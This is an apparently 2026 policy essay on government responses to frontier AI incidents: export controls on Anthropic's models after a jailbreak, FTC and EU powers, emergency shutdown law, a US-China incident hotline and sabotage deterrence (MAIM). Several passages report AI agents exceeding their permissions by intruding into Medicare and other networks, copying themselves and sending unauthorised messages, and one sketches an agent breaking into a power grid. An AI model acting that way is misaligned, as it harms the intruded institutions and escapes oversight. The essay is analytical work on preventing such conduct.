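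Talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. The order did not produce a general rule for the next model.

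The order also affected parties outside the dispute. Allied countries lost a tool for their cyberdefence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after a White House request, while objecting that this shouldn't become the norm. OpenAI was not under an order, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused the government.

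### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the Anthropic order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

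The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet it covered all foreigners. It also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the provision's notice process and whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

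The bigger legal problem is the meaning of "export". American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model weights plausibly receives technology, but a customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

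The government could reply that access does give away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the law could arguably cover answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. Even so, he says, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

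The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. In November the department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. The same rule formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule doesn't settle whether using a model is an export, so another order like June's would face the same challenge.

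An access ban is also poorly suited to an uncontrolled agent. The ban on Anthropic's models stopped customers from using them, but American employees could still run them inside the company. A ban on foreign users would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack a month later, which began in OpenAI's internal tests. Rozenshtein warns that such a ban could lock out the foreign researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

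### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies after the summer's incidents became known, or shortly before. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also wants senior executives to testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

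A subpoena could give investigators the kind of records that Australia's parliament had to accept without verification, though a subpoena can't stop an AI agent. If a company refuses to hand over the records, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply.

It is less clear that the companies broke the law the FTC enforces, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company had advertised safeguards it knew were weak, deception would be a simpler case to make than unfairness. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, but many of the agents' victims were institutions that hadn't bought anything from the developer.

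Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suggested in September that developers should be liable for hacks that result from cybersecurity tests in which they instructed the agents. That would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than the Medicare intrusion, where the agent was looking up public spending. Even if the FTC won a case, there might be no fine, because it generally can't impose one for a first violation of this law. It can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it. An order to monitor agents during training could matter more than a fine.

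Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. A senator's letter has no legal force by itself, but a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. A committee can't order a company to stop a model. From January, a Democratic majority will decide whether Senate committees pursue the matter.

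### What the European Commission can order

The EU has the clearest legal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these developers. It can first demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts and, where necessary, the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

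A developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers are only about four months old, so there is little practice to judge them by. On paper they have two advantages over the American order. The Commission can act on a safety problem directly, without having to treat it as an export, and the developer can find out in advance what the law requires. The Commission also controls access to a market that no large developer wants to lose, so it is in a much stronger position than Australia was.

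The Act largely exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. The 2026 incidents fell into this gap, because both the Medicare agent and the main model in the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. The Commission could still ask how a developer that sells models in Europe controls its risks, but it would have trouble recalling an unreleased model. A request for documents followed by an evaluation may also take months, which is too slow for an emergency in which an agent can copy itself to another server in minutes.

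### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon dropped its contract with Anthropic, turned to OpenAI and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or subvert, and it can shut a company out of defence work.

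In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays from Stanford University, the political scientist Amy Zegart defends the government's right to decide how it uses AI in war. She argues that nobody elected Anthropic, and that a company that makes a part for the F-35 fighter can't demand a veto over how pilots use the aircraft. She also thinks strictly requiring a human to approve each action could leave the country worse defended, for instance against an incoming nuclear missile.

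Curt Langlotz, a radiologist who works on medical AI, agrees that private companies shouldn't determine military strategy. But he says the government shouldn't threaten a company's existence over a difference in values with its leaders. Michele Elam, a humanities professor, adds that the government called Claude too dangerous while using it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran.

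Zegart makes a good case for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for the designation. A supplier that openly refuses certain uses isn't sabotaging anything, and the Pentagon could have protected itself by ending the contract. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious". Anthropic sued, and Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the case was still pending on 30 June.

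The dispute also made the June order harder to trust. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some people suspected the government of targeting the company. Retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and it never published a standard showing why Fable was different. A company has less reason to cooperate with a safety demand if it suspects the demand is a punishment.

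### Emergency powers

If a developer can't or won't stop a dangerous agent, a government may need to shut down a data centre or cut its network connection within hours. Several American laws might allow this, though Congress wrote none of them for that purpose.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, partly because the Act exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. The Act would be a weaker basis still for an order against an American company running its own model on its own computers.

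The Defense Production Act mainly helps the government get goods it needs by putting its orders ahead of other customers', so it is an awkward basis for making a company stop producing something. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report on very large training runs, but President Trump later revoked that order. The Communications Act of 1934 seems a better basis for ordering a shutdown, since it lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers would certainly argue over whether a runaway AI system amounts to a threat of war and whether a data centre is a wire communication facility.

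The government did not use any of these laws in June. OpenAI's pauses in training later in the year were also its own decisions, although it was under heavy public pressure.

Courts have helped shut down ordinary malicious software. In 2011 a federal judge let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, with servers that sent the malware a command to stop. This worked because the malware received its commands from those servers. An agent that runs on its own copy of the weights might not respond to anyone's commands, in which case officials would have to find and disconnect each computer it runs on.

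A law written for AI could specify which official may order a shutdown, what evidence is required and how quickly a judge must review the order. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. For an active agent, the review should come after the shutdown, since an unnecessary day offline is usually easier to repair than a day of uncontrolled spread. But the review still has to come quickly. The June order kept a product with hundreds of millions of users offline for more than two weeks, and no court ruled on the evidence.

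### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments can't enforce legal powers over AI developers if officials can't find the developers' computers. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Under the international agreement he has in mind, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes training cheaper.

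Governments can control the training of a model more easily than its use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch far smaller clusters of chips. They also couldn't be sure that a developer had deleted every copy, because training leaves many and the weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte.

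Barnett lists 15 ways to lose control and rates how easily governments could reverse each. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including cheaper training methods and the release of a model that can survive on its own. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. The other four, including states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible. He argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. They could start by tracking chips, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

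The June order supports his main point. Lutnick could shut down Fable with a letter because Anthropic held the weights and customers reached the model through its servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, thousands of people could have kept running their own copies. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly argues against using export controls on software at all, because they work only where there is a physical chokepoint.

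The timing is much less certain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A hundredfold fall would take about four years at the slowest rate and a little over one year at the fastest. A government might have time to negotiate a treaty at the slowest rate, but almost certainly not at the fastest.

His definition of a dangerous model is also broad, covering any model that someone could modify to help build a catastrophic one. Some existing models might already qualify, in which case some of the time to act has already passed. And if nobody can recognise the point of no return, a government trying to "act early" can't judge how much to sacrifice. That uncertainty is a good reason for steps with few downsides, such as incident reporting, but a weaker one for restricting research or chip sales.

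Partial control can still be useful. Barnett concedes that his measures matter less to governments willing to accept lower certainty. A law that made the few largest developers monitor their agents would have helped in 2026, even if a small laboratory had escaped it. The governments involved that year could still have taken physical control, because the agents ran on computers that known companies operated.

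### Whether compulsion makes companies hide problems

After the June order, a company that finds a jailbreak may hesitate to tell an official. The FTC's subpoenas similarly give lawyers reason to be careful about what their companies put in writing. Ferguson also helps lead the federal task force that wants companies to share such information, which makes it harder to assure them that the information won't be used against them.

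The objection is strong when a government punishes a company for finding a problem, but much weaker when it punishes the company for hiding one. The European fines are for misleading answers, so a company can avoid them by telling the truth. Subpoenas also make hiding a problem riskier, because employees may have to testify and destroying records under investigation can be a crime.

Anthropic promised to share more after the June order, including its findings on serious jailbreaks. This is some evidence against the objection, but the company made the promise while trying to get its models back online. A better test would be how it handles a damaging discovery when no order is in force.

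## Talks and warning channels between governments

A government can order a developer to stop an agent only where its own law applies. If an American company's agent gets into a Chinese network, the Chinese government has to deal with the US government, which may not yet know about the intrusion. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel through which each would warn the other of serious AI incidents. They have published very little about how it would work.

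### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

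The incident channel is a more modest idea. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on it in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. After the summit, the White House wrote that the two countries had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). The Chinese State Council's separate account used the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

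Both accounts also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use President Trump's term "super intelligence". The difference in terms is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble if an official later argued that an ordinary agent wasn't intelligent enough to count as super intelligence.

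Neither account defines an incident. The American government also hasn't disclosed who is responsible for the line or how fast they must respond, according to La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, but didn't say which incidents he meant.

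Trump and Xi were supposed to work out the details at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Their announcements were about other things, though Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

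The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, the governments would still have to decide which operations are "major" and how involved a human must be.

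Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no timetable and didn't explain what the guardrails would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The line is not yet in operation, as far as public reports show. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. This is one newspaper's account of a plan, so it doesn't establish that the officials met or opened the line.

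### How a warning would work

Suppose an American company is training an agent to forecast electricity prices. On a Saturday night, the company's monitors show that the agent was denied some data on a public website and then got into the internal network of a Chinese power operator. Neither government knows yet. Washington and Beijing have published no procedure for such a case, so the steps below sketch what a working one would need.

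The company first has to know whether an event counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked AFP whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A definition that covered every intrusion would overwhelm the warning line, since OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations in 2026. The two countries' computer emergency teams could handle most intrusions directly.

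Governments should use the urgent line to report an intrusion into a power network, even if the agent has damaged nothing, because they tend to see such access as preparation for war. In February 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of getting into American energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict, which China denied. Chinese officials who found an American agent in their own grid would suspect the same of the United States.

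Next, the company has to tell the American government, which no federal law clearly requires it to do. If it waits a month, as OpenAI did before telling Australia about Medicare, the Chinese operator may well find the agent first. The same problem exists in China, where laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP. In October researchers reported a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during tests of other companies' models, but it had found no deliberate targeting (Khaleej Times).

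Before promising that no official is behind the intrusion, the American duty officer writing the warning must ask the military and the intelligence agencies whether they have anyone in the same network. If they do, the promise may be false, and the Chinese search for the AI agent could expose their operatives. This risk might tempt officials to delay the warning, so the agreement should set a deadline of a few hours.

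The warning should contain

- the name of the operator, the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses the agent used,
- what the agent read, changed or left behind, as far as the company knows,
- whether the agent is still running and exactly when the company will stop it,
- a statement that no American official ordered the intrusion or is using the access, and
- the name of an engineer whom the operator can call, and the time of the next message.

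Some of these answers will be "unknown" on the first night. An incomplete warning sent immediately is still more useful than a complete one sent later, because the operator can start blocking addresses sooner.

Wu also asked who would staff each end of the line. In Beijing, someone has to be awake to read the message, know how to reach the power operator, and have access to whoever might order a response. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks in September, according to United Daily News, but neither will monitor the line overnight. OpenAI's email to Australia sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours, which would be too long for a warning about a power grid.

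The operator can then check the warning against its own records. If the addresses and times match, the Americans have at least described a real intrusion. If the company also promises to stop the agent at 04:00 and the traffic ends then, the Chinese engineers know that the sender controls the intruder. This doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a military hacker could also stop on time. The best evidence of intent is in the company's training records, and the two governments would need to agree beforehand on how much of them Chinese experts could see.

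Christopher LaRoche identified this gap in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. He called a hotline a possible "step in the right direction", but wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The checks above would help but wouldn't be conclusive. The operator should also search for intrusions missing from the warning. If it finds three more, it has good reason to doubt the rest of the message.

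While the Chinese engineers check, both governments have to hold back. The United States would keep its hackers out of the network, leave the records intact and say nothing in public about the flaw until the operator has repaired it. China could still block the agent and disconnect its own equipment, but it wouldn't retaliate against the company or the American grid for an agreed period, perhaps 72 hours. Neither side would raise its military alert because of the incident. The promise would lapse if the agent started switching off power.

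China might also find the agent before anyone in America does. It would then use the line to ask whether the agent was American, and Washington might not know. The agreement should let American officials answer "we don't know" for about a day, provided they start calling the developers immediately. Without such a rule, a Chinese official could easily take that answer for a lie.

### A false warning as cover for an attack

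A state that was really attacking could send the same message, blaming a runaway agent and asking for patience while it used the 72 hours to do more damage. This is a serious objection because the story would be believable after the incidents of 2026.

Under the procedure, the sender never asks the receiver to lower its defences, which can reduce the risk. The sender gives the power operator the intruder's addresses and tells it to search its network. Most attackers would avoid doing this, because access to a power network usually takes long preparation and a state that announces its access will probably lose it. The receiver agrees only to delay retaliation, and it may still retaliate if the damage begins or if the sender misses its own stopping time.

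An attacker could still sacrifice a minor intrusion to distract engineers from a more important one elsewhere. It could also send a true warning about a civilian agent and let its spies use the confusion. The receiver should therefore assume that any warning may be incomplete and search more widely.

China could also misuse the line by inventing an American intrusion and demanding a laboratory's records as proof of innocence. Washington would therefore have to hand over only material about the named network, which would sometimes not be enough to convince China when its complaint was honest.

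On balance, the warning line still seems worth having. Without it, a state that wants to blame a runaway agent can do so at a press conference, where it doesn't have to provide addresses or a stopping time. A doubtful warning leaves a government no worse informed than no warning would, as long as the government hasn't promised to believe it.

### The Moscow hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

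During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum the following June to create a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. The link, known as the "red telephone", used teleprinters. Leaders wrote messages in their own languages, which gave them time to think and gave translators an exact text. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so they would quickly notice if the link failed.

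The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, off the Egyptian coast, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward it and used the line to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Johnson's message had much the same purpose as a warning about an AI agent, to explain an alarming movement before the other side could misread it. But Soviet ships following the American fleet could see roughly what the aircraft did, while a Chinese power operator can't watch an agent in an American data centre.

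A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for an AI channel. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Negotiators could adapt both duties quite easily by requiring the state hosting an AI agent to warn the victim and make every effort to stop the agent. Because the agreement covers unexplained incidents, a government doesn't have to finish its investigation before it gives notice.

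The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and aircraft from each side had been flying low over the other's ships. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks such as pointing guns at a passing ship, and gave the two navies a common set of signals. It didn't limit how many ships either country had or where they could sail.

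Naval officers made the agreement work. They met every year to review the incidents one by one, mostly out of public view, and kept talking even when relations between their governments were very bad. By most accounts, dangerous encounters became less common. But the rules didn't help much when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed.

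These agreements were useful because they covered a narrow danger, named the people responsible and required neither country to give up weapons. An AI channel could have the same features, but it would be harder in one respect, because a navy commands its own ships, whereas the American government would be answering for a private company's software.

### Calls that China didn't take

China and the United States have had a direct line between their defence ministries since 2008, but getting someone to answer has been harder than setting up the line. In April 2001, before the line existed, American diplomats tried for hours to reach Chinese officials after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

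The clearest case came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States hadn't created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Senior military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

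Chinese officials often can't speak in a crisis until their leaders have agreed on a position, but some of their silence is policy. Beijing has long suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, and it suspends talks to show displeasure. The habit of suspending talks is more worrying than the suspicion, which hardly applies to an AI warning because China would benefit from hearing that an agent was in its power network.

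The AI dialogue is especially vulnerable to that habit because officials are preparing it through the same channels as trade talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and more friction is likely before the trade truce expires in January. If Beijing suspends economic talks over chips, the officials who should answer a warning may be forbidden to do so. The governments could avoid this by having duty officers staff the line and promising in writing to keep it open during disputes.

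The two militaries have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum could help if an AI agent entered a military network, but the 2023 refusal shows that one side may not talk even when a line exists.

Players in RAND's game wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis, and they also worried that AI agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications. A line that runs over the ordinary internet could fail in the emergency it was built for, or an agent could send false messages over it. Separate equipment, written messages and frequent tests, all used for the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, would make these problems less likely.

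### Warnings, guardrails and limits

Trump accepts warnings but has ruled out a slowdown. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He believed his country led China by at least a year and saw no reason to share its technology. In November he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States "in a deep second position". His "joint guardrails" fit this position only if they don't hold American companies back, and he hasn't given enough detail to tell whether they would.

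VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but most of them haven't called for measures that strong.

China talks more readily about risk, but it hasn't offered to slow down either. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90 percent adoption of products such as AI agents by 2030. Xi's demand for human control is compatible with building these systems as quickly as possible. In an editorial on 12 November, the state newspaper China Daily (2026) argued that the two countries should put cooperation first. It accused Washington of promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. From Beijing's point of view, the United States is already trying to slow AI development only in China.

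Some researchers think warnings are far from enough and, like Barnett, want an international agreement with verified limits on training. They argue that if a system could escape permanently, a warning would come too late to prevent it. This is a sound argument for an agreement, but reaching one would be hard. Both governments would have to let inspectors into their most valuable laboratories, and each would fear that the other had hidden some of its chips. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times).

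Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would require less of them than a treaty, because each could impose the duties on its own companies without counting the other's chips. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could be a start. The Medicare case showed, though, that such duties would also have to cover models still in training.

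## Sabotage, and the threat of it, against a rival's AI project

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government afraid that its rival's AI project will succeed would threaten to sabotage it. A hotline for reporting accidents doesn't address that fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

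### The argument for MAIM

A state that learns its rival is close to superintelligence may fear either that the rival will keep control of the system or that it will lose control. A rival that keeps control may be able to invent weapons faster than anyone can respond to them, and perhaps to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Sabotage addresses both fears, so the state doesn't have to decide which outcome is more likely.

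Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully would not reassure Russia. They expect the most dangerous moment to come when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next, which they call an "intelligence recursion". A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. Mistakes would also matter most during this period, when there would be the least human supervision.

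A state worried about a rival's AI project would start with spying, which intelligence agencies already do. It could then secretly interfere with the project, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally destroy data centres or their power supply. Each step would show the rival how seriously the state took the threat and leave some time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry out such sabotage, because the leading projects depend on huge data centres and most laboratories have lax security. If every major power knows that its project is vulnerable, none should try to race far ahead.

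MAIM could easily go wrong, so its proponents attach conditions. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they couldn't tolerate and what steps they would take against them. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. They would also let each other monitor large projects, for example by checking where chips are and inspecting data centres.

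Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects against sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A country that followed this advice would have to leave some of its most valuable computers open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state attacks a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression and sabotage is self-defence. That reply is fair if the rival is making such a bid, but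 the state that carries out the sabotage is the only one that decides whether the rival is doing so.

### Three claims and two conclusions

Supporters and critics of MAIM often argued past each other, partly because the original paper mixed a prediction with a recommendation. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates them. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, although the roles could be reversed. Russia may have even more reason to sabotage, he notes, because it can't compete in AI. He restates the argument as three claims:

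- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If China expects this, it will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months.
- If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three claims are true, the United States won't develop superintelligence on its own. This prediction comes with a recommendation that people try to bring this situation about, on the grounds that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, for instance because they think the risk of nuclear war is too high.

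Delaney puts the probability of the first claim at about 70 percent and of each of the others at about 60 percent, given the claims before it. Multiplying these gives the prediction a probability of about 25 percent. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Sabotage would therefore fail to produce restraint in about two of every five cases. Some of those would end in war, and in others the United States might continue its project in better-protected buildings.

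These are one researcher's guesses, and the calculation leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race and China never has to attack. Delaney discusses this possibility, but his second claim requires attacks that cause a delay, so 25 percent is probably a little low as an estimate of how often MAIM would restrain the leader.

### Seeing the danger in time

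China has capable spies, and Delaney doubts that American laboratories could keep them out. He also expects the final stage of progress to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for China to notice. If it took too long, China could keep up and would have less reason to attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. These are all forecasts, since nobody has observed an intelligence recursion.

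China's leaders would also have to believe what their spies told them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that analysts in both countries' security services already understand the stakes. They may well be right, but those analysts would still have to persuade their leaders to risk a war over superintelligence.

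The events of 2026 suggest that watching a project closely may not be enough. OpenAI took until July to understand what its agents' unauthorised messages meant. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the same records would have needed to understand them better than OpenAI did.

China might also see the project clearly and decide to accept the result. It could steal the model weights and catch up, though it has fewer chips to run them on. Its nuclear weapons might also still protect it. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would probably fail to disable every warhead, which could leave dozens for retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces. Chinese leaders have much less reason to attack if they agree with Fearon, but otherwise they may fear a first strike and become quicker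 to use their own weapons in a crisis.

### The missing red line

Deterrence usually needs a line that the other side knows not to cross. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could advance in steps so small that none of them would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds its successors without people. They argue that a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting it. But AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, which Rendall and colleagues describe as arguably an early stage of the same process. A laboratory could go from using AI for most of its research to using it for all of it without any change visible to outsiders.

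They also reply that a line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots near NATO countries, who have to guess what would get them shot down. These examples are weaker than they look, because both sides can see a blackout or an aircraft. An AI project could cross the line inside a company's computers, and its rival might find out late or wrongly think it had happened.

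Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a state could use mild sabotage early on to show its rival what it won't tolerate. Yet they claim elsewhere that MAIM would work even if nobody could tell who was responsible. Anonymous sabotage may slow a project, but the victim can't learn much from it, because it might take the damage for an engineering fault or blame the wrong country. Since the intrusions of 2026, it might also suspect another company's uncontrolled agent. If a government asked about the sabotage through the incident channel, it would probably get a denial whatever the cause.

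### Whether sabotage would work

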